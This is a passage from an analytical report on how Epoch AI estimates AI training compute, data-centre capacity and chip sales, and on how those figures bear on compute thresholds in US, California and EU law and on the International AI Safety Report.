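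The choice of number format also affects comparisons between countries. In the dataset that Pilz and colleagues compiled, American machines had a combined speed of 9.1 × 10^20 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic in March 2025, and Chinese machines had 1.9 × 10^20, a ratio of about five to one. Measured in H100-equivalents, the same machines came to 850,000 and 110,000, or nearly eight to one. The ratios probably differ because many of the Chinese machines use chips that are not much faster in 8-bit arithmetic than in 16-bit.

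### The 2025 supercomputer study

Pilz and colleagues built this dataset, which became Epoch's GPU clusters database, mainly through automated Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster". The searches covered January 2019 to March 2025, one 12-day period at a time. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify about 2,500 possible machines from more than 20,000 web pages, then checked these machines by hand. They added entries from the Top500, a long-running public ranking of supercomputers, and from Epoch's database of notable models. To be included, a machine had to be on a single campus and have at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading AI machine when it started up. About 500 machines from 2019 onwards met these conditions.

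The main trends come from 57 machines that were among the ten fastest when they began operating. Their speed grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, half through more chips and half through faster ones. Their hardware cost grew by a factor of 1.9 a year, and their power needs doubled each year. The leader in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, needed about 300 megawatts and had cost about $7 billion in hardware. The 90% range for that cost runs from about a third of the estimate to about three times it. Companies owned around 80% of the computing power in the dataset, up from 40% in 2019.

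The dataset covered an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI computing power, and the coverage was very uneven. It included 43% of Meta's estimated chips, less than 4% of Google's TPUs and nothing from Apple. Pilz and colleagues therefore avoided comparing companies. The trends for the leading machines should be more reliable, since owners like to announce their largest systems, but the researchers found a matching machine for only about half of the 25 largest training runs.

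The growth rate has held up well so far. Growth of 2.5 times a year from Colossus in March 2025 would put the largest site at about 950,000 H100-equivalents in late November 2026. Epoch's newer data-centre tracker puts the largest site at 1.11 million, though it defines a site more loosely, allowing buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart.

The study's data are weakest for China. Chinese announcements often omit the type and number of chips, or give one total for several campuses. After American sanctions on its supercomputing centres, China stopped submitting machines to the Top500 in 2022. Pilz and colleagues found only about 2,000 of the more than 200,000 H800s and A800s, which Nvidia had made for the Chinese market, and none of roughly a million H20s. They compared their total with a figure from the market research firm IDC and still estimated that their data covered 10–20% of China's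 computing power, the same share as in the United States. If IDC's figure is too low, they covered less.

China's share of the dataset rose from about 20% in 2019 to 40% at the start of 2022, then fell to 15% by March 2025. Pilz and colleagues say they don't know whether the rise was real. Outsiders can't easily check, because the paper leaves out how the researchers found Chinese machines. The researchers withheld this because Chinese websites cited in earlier reports had been censored or replaced with malware.

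### Data centres from satellite images and permits

Web searches find only what owners choose to announce, but large data centres are also visible in satellite images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre tracker explains that staff look for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, a combination that warehouses and factories rarely have. Repeated images show when builders cleared the land and put the roofs on. Local authorities also publish permits for the diesel generators, often with the number and size of each. These permits show what a company plans to build as well as what it has already built.

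Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a site's cooling equipment is a good guide to its power. Epoch collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and used them to model how cooling capacity depends on the type of unit and the number and size of its fans. Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, and the model estimated their total cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

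Epoch uses the cooling capacity to estimate the IT power, which is the power available to the computing equipment. It then infers which chips the owner was probably installing at the time from its estimates of which companies had bought which chips, and divides the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server's power. So unless the owner has disclosed the chips, converting the photograph into a figure in H100-equivalents requires estimating both the site's power and its chip type.

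Where Epoch AI had another estimate of IT power, the cooling model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of it. Epoch had adjusted the model using some of the same comparisons, so new sites may show larger errors. Epoch expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4. Mistaking one kind of cooling for another can cause much larger errors. Epoch first estimated an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for one building at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, because staff had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The model doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside.

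The tracker can cover data centres even in countries that publish little information. For Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists 170 megawatts of IT power, 81,000 H100-equivalents and a capital cost of $6.4 billion. Epoch AI judged from an image of 18 August 2026 that one building was operating, partly because coloured streaks over the cooling towers suggested the fans were turning. The site has 18% of the power of Colossus 2, the largest data centre by computing capacity, but only 7% of its computing capacity, so Huawei's chips seem to do much less computation per watt than those in Colossus 2.

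The $6.4 billion cost figure deserves less weight because Epoch calculated it from the power estimate and has no separate evidence of what Huawei paid. Epoch assumes a cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power everywhere, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12 billion is for land and construction.

Outsiders can inspect much of this work, though the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* criticises Epoch for not detailing how to analyse the images. SemiAnalysis sells companies a rival tracker, and its findings sometimes differ from Epoch's. *Data Centers 2026*, a guide to the largest sites from the newsletter Data Center Richness, notes that Epoch expected Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, to be the first to reach one gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

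### Chip sales from company accounts

Chip makers rarely say how many AI chips they sell, but listed companies have to report revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the sales database takes Nvidia's quarterly revenue from computing products, subtracts a few per cent for software and cloud services, and splits the rest among chip types based on executives' remarks to investors. It then divides each chip type's share by an average price to get the number of chips.

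In the financial year to January 2025, for example, Nvidia's computing revenue was $102.3 billion. If about 80% of it came from the H100 and the similar H200, at an average of $28,200 each, Nvidia sold about 2.9 million of them. Epoch's 2024 price range of $25,000 to $32,000 would put the number between 2.6 and 3.3 million.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next, called Blackwell, outside China. Epoch AI's estimates were 4.3 million and 2.5 million. Epoch had raised its price range for the H100 generation partly in response to Huang's statement, so the first comparison is not a fully independent test. The 15% shortfall for Blackwell is probably a better guide to the method's accuracy, and it is small by the standards of Epoch's other estimates.

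Estimates are harder to make for the other chipmakers. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's accounts and the chips' price from manufacturing costs plus a profit margin. For Huawei, it combines analysts' estimates. Epoch AI is least confident in its figures for Amazon, where large known data centres set a minimum but little else is certain.

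The database counts chips that are ready to install, some of which will not be running yet. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates the database's first published total to 8 January 2026 and reports that the chips needed over 10 gigawatts. Epoch's power figures in this database cover only the chips, so the data centres housing them would need about 20 gigawatts.

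Epoch's latest totals for data centres and chips are:

| Quantity | Estimate | Date | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power capacity of 96 tracked data centres | 15.1 GW for computing, 19.6 GW in all | Late November 2026 | Most single-site estimates within a factor of 1.4 |
| Largest site by computing power (Colossus 2) | 1.11 million H100-equivalents | Late November 2026 | No range given |
| Largest site by IT power (New Carlisle) | 1,037 MW | Late November 2026 | As for other sites |
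| AI chips delivered since 2022 | Over 15 million H100-equivalents | January 2026 | Most of the underlying ranges span a factor of two |
| TPUs shipped in one quarter | 2 million H100-equivalents | Third quarter of 2026 | No range given |

The 15 million figure is now well out of date. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. It has found some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

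Epoch estimates that the tracked sites hold 46% of world capacity by dividing the capacity it has found there through its satellite work by the total it infers from its chip-sales database. If it has undercounted chips sold, this share is too high. In October 2026 it added a third source, customs records, to estimate where chips end up. Using these, it estimates that 72% of the computing power delivered since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips that China makes itself. Smuggled chips are a particular problem for this method. For example, Epoch found that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

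## Legal texts: what part the data played in setting thresholds

Laws seldom cite their sources, and the evidence that Epoch's data shaped the original 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds is mostly circumstantial. Officials chose both numbers in 2023, when OpenAI had published no compute figure for GPT-4 and Epoch kept the best-known public list of estimates, so it is plausible that governments relied on Epoch's data, as people who follow AI policy often say. There is much better evidence that Epoch's data and its director have played a part in attempts to change the thresholds.

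### The American figure of 10^26

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required developers to report to the Commerce Department on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, and a separate one for computing clusters with a theoretical speed of 10^20 operations a second. Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to define better technical conditions and keep them up to date, and the figures in the order were to apply until then. The drafters gave no reason for the figures in the text and cited no source.

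The main figure, 10^26 FLOP, fits Epoch's data, but almost any source would have led to it. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so a drafter who wanted to exempt every existing model and catch the next generation could have gone up to the next power of ten. The result would have been the same if GPT-4 had taken half as much compute as Epoch thinks, or four times as much. The press had reported details of GPT-4's hardware by July 2023. The White House was also negotiating voluntary safety commitments with OpenAI and other developers that summer, so officials could have asked OpenAI directly.

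The order's cluster threshold may have been set another way. A cluster at that threshold would need about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations at its theoretical speed, or 29 days at 40% utilisation. The threshold therefore covers machines that could finish a 10^26-operation training run in about a month. Someone could have worked that out from chip specifications without looking at any list of models.

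President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A few days earlier, the Commerce Department had issued the AI Diffusion Framework, export rules that would have required a licence to send a model's parameters abroad if the developer had kept them private and used at least 10^26 operations in training. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the framework, shortly before most of it was due to take effect. Commerce officials may have consulted Epoch's series when they chose 10^26, but they did not need new data to keep a threshold the government was already using.

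The threshold survives in state law, including New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, and California's SB 53. The wording of SB 53 is a good clue to where its number came from. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* quotes the law as defining a frontier model by "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". Biden's order used the same phrase, including the slightly odd "integer or", whereas researchers who work with Epoch's database normally just write FLOP. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had also used the figure in SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Wiener most likely took the number from the federal order for the first bill and kept it for the second.

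Experts had a documented influence on SB 53, but on parts of the law other than its compute threshold. Newsom convened a group of AI researchers in 2024, and in June 2025 they published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). A month later, Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* credited the group's recommendations for the bill's new transparency duties. The legislature's findings, reproduced in *California SB 53* (2025) by ETO, a Georgetown University project that tracks technology policy, cite the report on the advance of AI capabilities and the risks that could follow. Newsom repeated in State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) that the law built on the group's recommendations. None of these statements credits the group with the threshold. The 10^26 figure can't have originated with the group, because it was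 in Wiener's first bill before the group had reported, though the report may have encouraged legislators to keep it.

Politics clearly shaped SB 53's revenue threshold. The bill places its heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, which it defines by annual revenue as well as compute. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to answer opponents' concerns. For the same reason, they dropped the bill's coverage of models below the compute threshold and removed the state Attorney General's power to make adjustments by regulation.

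### The European figure of 10^25

Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Act defines such capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Recital 111 justifies a compute threshold on the grounds that compute roughly indicates capability, and it calls for adjustments as technology changes, but it doesn't explain why lawmakers started at 10^25.

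The European Commission came closer to giving a reason in questions and answers it published after the deal. It described the threshold as capturing the most advanced models of the time, namely GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Neither OpenAI nor Google had published a compute figure for these models, so the Commission must have had an estimate. This is the best circumstantial evidence for the common claim. Epoch was an obvious source, but the Commission could also have used press reports or private information from the companies, and it didn't say where the estimate came from.

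Writing for the Commission's own science service in 2025, Erben and colleagues could only infer what the negotiators had intended. They wrote that the threshold was "likely" set to capture models that matched the most advanced ones at the time of drafting. Sevilla, Epoch's director, was a co-author, and the editors worked at the Joint Research Centre, which had given the Commission scientific support on the Act since 2020. Few people would have been better placed to cite a document showing that Epoch's data had determined the threshold. Such a document may exist, but the fact that they had to infer the intent makes secondhand claims about the origin of 10^25 hard to take on trust.

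According to the study's editors, the Joint Research Centre worked with two outside experts on an internal study of the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which began after the December 2023 agreement. That internal study concluded that the rules needed further scientific work. Much of the detailed technical examination of the threshold therefore came after politicians had written it into the law.

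### The Joint Research Centre study

The further work took place between September 2024 and June 2025. The Joint Research Centre set up a pool of 15 outside experts and managed it in close collaboration with the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The experts produced six studies, and the one on compute thresholds has close ties to Epoch. Sevilla and Lennart Heim are among its authors. Heim had co-written the 2022 paper from which Epoch grew, and the acknowledgements thank Pablo Villalobos, another author of that paper.

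Erben and colleagues use Epoch's data throughout their analysis. They use one Epoch chart to divide the growth of training compute since 2018 into more chips, faster chips and longer runs. They use another, which plots 231 language models, to show that larger training runs make models better at predicting text. This is the main scientific argument for using compute as a threshold. They also use Epoch's database to project how many models will exceed 10^25 FLOP.

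Their main recommendation is to raise the threshold to 10^26. They think that 10^25 covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that a regulator has the staff to assess only a limited number properly. They would use a compute threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The threshold would then be relative, so a model as capable as last year's leader could fall outside it simply because other developers had built more advanced ones.

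That is a choice about the purpose of the law, and data can't settle it. If legislators care about a fixed level of capability, better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold over time, because developers need less and less compute to reach that level. Erben and colleagues recognise this, but they also see reasons for raising it, namely a regulator's limited capacity and the possibility that society will learn to cope with risks that once seemed serious. They recommend 10^26, though they concede that 10^25 "may be reasonable depending on regulatory goals".

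Epoch is neutral in the sense that it makes no official policy recommendations, though its director put his name to this study's recommendation, which would have freed many developers from legal duties. The study carries a note that authorship implies neither agreement with every claim nor endorsement by an author's employer, so the advice isn't formally Epoch's. But readers who see an Epoch director recommend a threshold on the basis of Epoch charts probably won't find that distinction very helpful.

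Erben and colleagues are less clear about how to update the threshold. Their summary suggests reviews twice a year, with input from technical experts. In the main text they "gravitate towards" continuous assessment by a permanent body, because periodic committees could miss important trends and would build up less expertise. The AI Office could do both by watching developments all year and holding a formal review every six months. With training compute growing four- to fivefold a year, each review would need to allow for the largest runs roughly doubling before the next one.

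They also consider a threshold that moves automatically, for example one that stays a factor of ten below the largest known training run. Epoch's list would then nearly determine the legal threshold. With Grok 4 as the largest entry, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. But that entry is partly guesswork, and if it were three times too high, the threshold would be too. They object that developers would find it hard to plan and that leading companies might time their disclosures to move the threshold. The threshold would also not account for better algorithms.

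Tying the threshold to the growth trend would avoid dependence on a single model, but the threshold could rise too fast. If the Commission had set it at 10^26 FLOP in October 2025, when the study came out, and then raised it four- to fivefold a year, it would have stood between 5 × 10^26 and 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP by December 2026. That is at or above the largest run that Epoch knew of in September, so the rule would have covered almost no known model. The largest runs may have grown more slowly than the trend, or Epoch may not have found them.

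A further proposal would use research like Epoch's in enforcement. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators keep a database of large computing clusters and their owners to help find developers who fail to declare a large training run. Regulators could then look more closely at companies with big enough clusters. Cloud providers could also have to identify customers who rent a lot of computing power, as banks must identify theirs. Erben and colleagues warn that the AI Act may not give regulators the legal authority for this.

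The authors think they would probably have given different advice a year earlier, before reasoning models appeared, and they acknowledge that they based much of their guidance on limited data and informal conversations with employees of AI companies. The editors describe the contents as the authors' opinion, not the Commission's position. The study is therefore evidence that the Commission asked for and received advice from people close to Epoch, but not that the Commission wants a threshold of 10^26.

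### What the Commission took from it

The clearest official use of the experts' work is in the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, which explain who has to follow the rules on general-purpose models. When the Commission announced the six studies that October, it wrote that the experts' work had "informed" these guidelines. The editors of the collection are a little more specific, writing that the experts gave input as part of a public consultation. The experts' influence therefore went beyond being cited, but neither the Commission nor the editors identify which expert affected which rule, and the studies came out three months after the guidelines.

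The guidelines describe the same two methods of calculating training compute as Erben and colleagues. They also allow a margin of error, as the study had suggested, by asking developers for a figure that they believe is accurate to within 30%. The resemblance may reflect the study's influence, but both methods were standard by then and another expert could have proposed the same things. The Commission still needs figures from developers because even a good outside estimate would fall well short of the 30% standard. Epoch's best confidence grade allows for an error of up to a factor of three.

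The guidelines also contain a new rule of thumb, under which the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Developers of these models have duties such as keeping technical documentation, which are lighter than the duties for models above 10^25 FLOP. The Commission may have borrowed the 10^23 figure from Epoch, which had been using it as the cut-off for "large-scale" models since 2024.

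The Commission gives a different reason for its threshold. A recital of the AI Act mentions models with at least a billion parameters, and the Commission chose 10^23 FLOP as roughly the compute needed to train a model of that size on a large amount of data. By the usual formula, those two figures imply about 17 trillion training tokens, slightly more than Meta used for Llama 3.1. The Commission had proposed 10^22 in its consultation draft that April. Raising the threshold tenfold within three months suggests a judgement about which developers to include, which was not obviously for Erben and colleagues to make. The collection has a separate study on what counts as a general-purpose model.

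The guidelines did not change the 10^25 threshold, and could not have, because guidelines only interpret the law. To change the threshold, the Commission has to adopt a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament or the member states can block.

Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported on 9 April that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged an update and tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the coming months. The Commission's power to enforce the rules was due to begin that August. Bertuzzi described the delay as an early test of whether the Act could keep up with the market without making the law unpredictable for companies.

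The Digital Omnibus, a package that amended the AI Act in 2026, was another opportunity to set a new threshold. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, so Bertuzzi's report five months later gives some reason to think that the proposal did not include one. Parliament and the member states could in principle have added one during the negotiations, but one prominent addition was unrelated to compute. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, the package introduced the ban on apps that generate sexual images of people without their consent, which took effect in December 2026. The Omnibus would have answered the experts' request only if it put a new number in Article 51.

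The 10^25 threshold does not always decide how a model is classified. The AI Office can classify a model below it as posing systemic risk if it judges the capabilities or impact to be equivalent, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses none. These exceptions make an outdated threshold less harmful, but they also create more work for the regulator, and the shortage of people to do that work was one of the main reasons for wanting a higher threshold.

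### The American dispute of autumn 2026

In the United States, a proposal to introduce the same number caused an argument. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been circulating a draft federal AI safety bill among members of Congress, and Politico published a leaked copy on 16 October 2026 (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). The draft treated models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier models, a threshold one-tenth of California's.

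David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected the next day that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He accepted that some of the ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, according to the start of the post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appealed for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he argued that large companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones, so the rule might protect the companies it was meant to restrain.

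Sacks put the proposed threshold at about a hundredth of the compute behind leading models, which implies that those models used roughly 10^27 FLOP. EconoTimes gives no source for that figure. The largest entry in Epoch's database, Grok 4, is at about half that level. But Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and at Epoch's estimated growth rate of five times a year, the largest runs would have passed 10^27 FLOP by the end of that year. Sacks might have rounded up Epoch's figure, extended its trend or heard the number from someone at a company. The discrepancy makes little difference to the argument, because a threshold 50 times below the largest known run is still far below the frontier.

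The cost of reaching 10^25 is a better test of the objection. A developer would need about 3.5 million H100-hours if it trained in 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, and about twice as many in 16-bit. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that is $7 million to $14 million. A well-funded start-up can afford this, so Sacks is right that the threshold would reach beyond the largest companies. It would also reach more companies over time, because the cost would halve in a little over two years if computing power per dollar kept improving at the rate Cottier and colleagues found.

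Whether a threshold of 10^25 would cover "most of Silicon Valley" depends on how the law counts the original training, because many start-ups build on models that someone else trained. California's law counts the compute that the company itself used. A start-up that fine-tunes a model already above 10^26 can produce a frontier model, but it doesn't become a frontier developer unless its own compute also exceeds 10^26. A federal law with the same rule would exempt most of these companies, even with a threshold of 10^25.

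Safety advocates attacked Anthropic's leaked draft bill as too weak. Hashim judged it much weaker than a rival proposal, the FRONTIER Act, and thought it might make the release of a dangerous model legally harder to stop. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 20 October, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that Anthropic had promised to revise the bill.

The 10^25 compute threshold in Anthropic's draft bill can't have come from California law, which uses 10^26. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, as saying that the draft's "risk threshold" came directly from California law, but he was talking about how much harm counts as catastrophic. California sets that at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The draft's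 compute threshold matches the European one, but that alone doesn't show that Anthropic copied it, and a match with Epoch's data wouldn't show that the figure came from there either.

### California's review of its own threshold

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model every year, with the first report to the legislature due by 1 January 2027. The department can only recommend changes, so moving the threshold would require a new law. It invited public comments until 1 June 2026. State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, the official register entry for the review, listed no completed report as of August.

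The California Department of Technology's page about the review lists what the department must consider, but doesn't mention Epoch or any other dataset. Two of the criteria affect how useful such data is. The department must prefer definitions that let developers know early, if possible before training starts, whether the law will cover them. Compute meets this criterion well because developers plan it in advance. The department must also prefer definitions that people outside the company can verify. The evidence that compute meets this criterion is much weaker, because although Epoch can usually tell when a model is far above or far below 10^26, its estimates may not be good enough to decide for a model near that threshold.

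The department must also align its recommendation with any federal definition Congress adopts, as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow, and this criterion could matter more than any estimate. California has already taken its threshold from the federal government once. If a federal law set the threshold at 10^25, as Anthropic's draft does, California could recommend lowering its figure by a factor of ten, whatever the data showed about the largest models.

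Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises a separate report for Newsom in November 2026. The report's recommendations include independent testing throughout a model's development, state power to order an emergency shutdown, and limits on AI systems that design their own successors. The summary includes no new compute threshold among the recommendations. The report also calls for the state to set baseline standards for "all AI companies". If legislators took that literally, the compute threshold would no longer determine which companies had to meet the standards.

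The Department of Technology's review may leave a clearer record than the decisions of 2023 did. The department's privacy notice allows it to publish every comment it received, with the sender's name. If it does, anyone can check whether Epoch took part, which other contributors relied on Epoch's figures, and whether the department followed their advice.

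## Citations: the International AI Safety Report, official reports and think tanks

Epoch's part in reports is much easier to trace than its part in laws, because reports have footnotes. The most prominent of these reports is the International AI Safety Report, which governments agreed to support at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, the British government publishes it, and about 30 countries nominate experts who comment on drafts. (The United States nominated a Commerce Department official for the first edition but is not among the countries listed for the second.) The report is meant to give governments a shared account of what AI can do and what could go wrong, including how fast training compute is growing. It contains no policy recommendations. Epoch is the source of the growth figures in both editions,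 which are about fourfold a year in *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) and about fivefold in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

### What the Report takes from Epoch

Three of the five data charts in the background chapter of the 2026 edition come from Epoch. They show benchmark scores, the training compute of leading models since 2012, and AI companies' revenue. The section on how capabilities may develop by 2030 relies on Epoch more than any other section does. Of the 89 references it introduces, 17 are Epoch publications. Another three are papers by people from Epoch, though two of these are the preprint and conference versions of the same paper.

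| Quantity | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute | About 4 times a year | About 5 times a year |
| Growth in training data | 2.5 times a year | 2.5 times a year |
| Gains in algorithmic efficiency | 3 times a year, "higher uncertainty" | 2 to 6 times a year |
| Cost of the largest runs | Over $1 billion for some models by 2027 | About $500 million now, $1–10 billion for the next generation |
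| Power for the largest run in 2030 | 1–5 gigawatts | 4–16 gigawatts |
| Limits on text data | Demand could exhaust public text by 2030 | About 10^13 tokens of high-quality text online |

Every figure in the 2026 column is cited to Epoch or to a paper its staff co-wrote. The last figure is hard to accept as a limit, since Meta had already trained Llama 3.1 on 15.6 trillion tokens (1.56 × 10^13) in 2024.

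The 2025 International AI Safety Report used Epoch's data for charts of science test scores and training compute. Another chart showed how much training runs could grow by 2030 given constraints from power, chips, data and communication delays. According to its caption, the estimates were uncertain by many orders of magnitude.

Reports sometimes make broader claims than the Epoch pages they cite. Bengio and colleagues write that current frontier training runs cost about $500 million in compute, citing a general Epoch page of trends and another about a single model, Grok 4. They also write that AI companies spend most of their compute budgets on research and development, but the page they cite covers only OpenAI in 2024. Both claims may well be true of other companies, but the cited pages don't show it.

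The International AI Safety Report treats uncertainty unevenly. In the 2025 edition, the caption of the training compute chart said that the estimates should be accurate within a factor of two, or five for recent undisclosed models such as GPT-4. Epoch's database grades its GPT-4 figure as Speculative, which allows for a factor of 31, so the chart made the estimate look much more certain than the database did. The caption of the 2026 chart gives no error range. It says that the largest runs have "likely exceeded" 10^26 FLOP, which is a fairly safe claim, because Epoch's estimate for Grok 4 would have to be five times too high for that model to fall below that level. But readers need an error range to judge whether a particular model is above a legal threshold.

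The range for algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same performance, was preserved much better. Bengio and colleagues explain that the central estimate is threefold a year and that the researchers couldn't rule out anything from twofold to sixfold. But they then mistakenly write that at the upper end of the range, developers could match today's capabilities with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. Four years of sixfold gains would cut the requirement about 1,300-fold. The 10-to-100-fold figure fits the lower and middle parts of the range, where four years would give 16-fold and 81-fold.

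People from Epoch helped write both editions. Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho were in the writing group in 2025. Ho was in it again in 2026, and Jaime Sevilla and Jean-Stanislas Denain commented informally on drafts of that edition. Tom Davidson, whom the 2026 edition lists under the research organisation Forethought, appears to be the Tom Davidson on Epoch AI's board. Neither edition attributes passages to individual writers.

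Ho is the first author of the paper behind the efficiency range, and it probably helped to have a writer who knew its limits. But because some of the people who produced Epoch's figures also helped write the report, its use of them doesn't show that a panel of outsiders compared the available sources and chose Epoch's. They were a small minority of the more than 30 writers, and the reviewers included people who expect AI to change the economy slowly, such as Arvind Narayanan of Princeton.

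OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta also had a chance to object, since all four are on the 2026 list of industry reviewers and each knows how much compute it used. They might have pointed out a badly wrong figure for one of their own models, or they might have preferred to keep quiet. xAI isn't on the list, although its Grok 4 had the largest training run Epoch knows of and is the main source for the $500 million.

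### Tracing one figure

Epoch calculates the growth rate of training compute by fitting a trend line to the frontier models in its database. The slope gives the yearly growth, but it doesn't include the confidence grades of the individual estimates. Leaving them out does little harm as long as the errors are similar in every year.

The errors may differ from year to year, however, because developers used to disclose much more than they do now. If Epoch's figures were correct for 2020 but double the true values for 2025, measured growth of fivefold a year would mean actual growth of about 4.3-fold.

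Epoch published the result in a 2024 article whose title gives growth of "4-5x per year" for frontier models. In the 2025 edition of the Report, Bengio used the lower figure, fourfold growth a year, for "cutting-edge" models, "flagship" models, notable systems and the average machine learning model. The differences between these groups can be large. According to the same edition, notable models in 2010 took about ten billion times less compute than the largest models of 2023, but fourfold annual growth over those 13 years multiplies compute by only 67 million. The larger number comes from comparing notable models in 2010 with the very largest in 2023.

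In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues make it clearer that they mean the most compute-intensive models. They cite the 2024 article and Epoch's trends page for growth of "about 5x per year", but omit Epoch's 90% range of four to six. Over five years, fivefold annual growth multiplies compute by about 3,000, the only one of these multiples that the Report gives, while fourfold growth multiplies it by about 1,000 and sixfold by nearly 8,000.

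The Report also contains two other projections for 2030 that differ from this one. The figures below assume that "today" means Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Projection in the 2026 edition | Implied largest run in 2030 |
|---|---|
| 125 times today's compute | 6 × 10^28 FLOP |
| 10,000 times GPT-4 | 2 × 10^29 FLOP |
| 3,000 times today's compute | 1.5 × 10^30 FLOP |

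The highest figure is 24 times the lowest. The figures of 125 and 3,000 both seem to come from fivefold yearly growth, over three years and five years respectively. The figure of 10,000 was already in the 2025 edition, where it fitted fourfold yearly growth, and the later edition apparently kept it when it raised the yearly rate.

This affects Bengio and colleagues' conclusion that chip production is unlikely to stop the trend before 2030. They argue that production could support a training run 100,000 times the size of GPT-4's, while the trend requires one 10,000 times the size. At fivefold growth from Grok 4, the trend would require a run about 70,000 times the size. That is still within the limit, but the limit would be about 1.4 times what the trend requires instead of ten times. A policymaker who read only the section's summary would see the figure of 125 but nothing about this smaller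 margin.

The 2025 International AI Safety Report projected that, if recent trends continued, some models would be trained by the end of 2026 with roughly 100 times the compute of 2023's largest, or about 2 × 10^27 FLOP. That deadline is near, and Grok 4, still the largest known training run in September, is well short of the projection at about 24 times GPT-4's compute.

Others repeat Epoch's figures from the Report without naming Epoch. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary on a law firm's blog, credits "the Report" for the claims that computing power has grown exponentially since 2012 and that the largest runs have passed 10^26 FLOP. A lawyer who repeats these claims to a client will be citing a panel of experts from 30 countries, although the original source is Epoch, whose figure for the largest model is partly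 guesswork.

Governments also add some authority to the Report. The Australian Department of Industry's web page *International AI safety report 2026* (2025, since updated) presents it as scientific information to support policymaking. That is a fair description of the Report as a whole, but its figures vary widely in quality. Readers who find the Report through this page have to follow the footnotes back to Epoch's database to find out whether a developer disclosed a number or someone estimated it.

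### Central banks, agencies and think tanks

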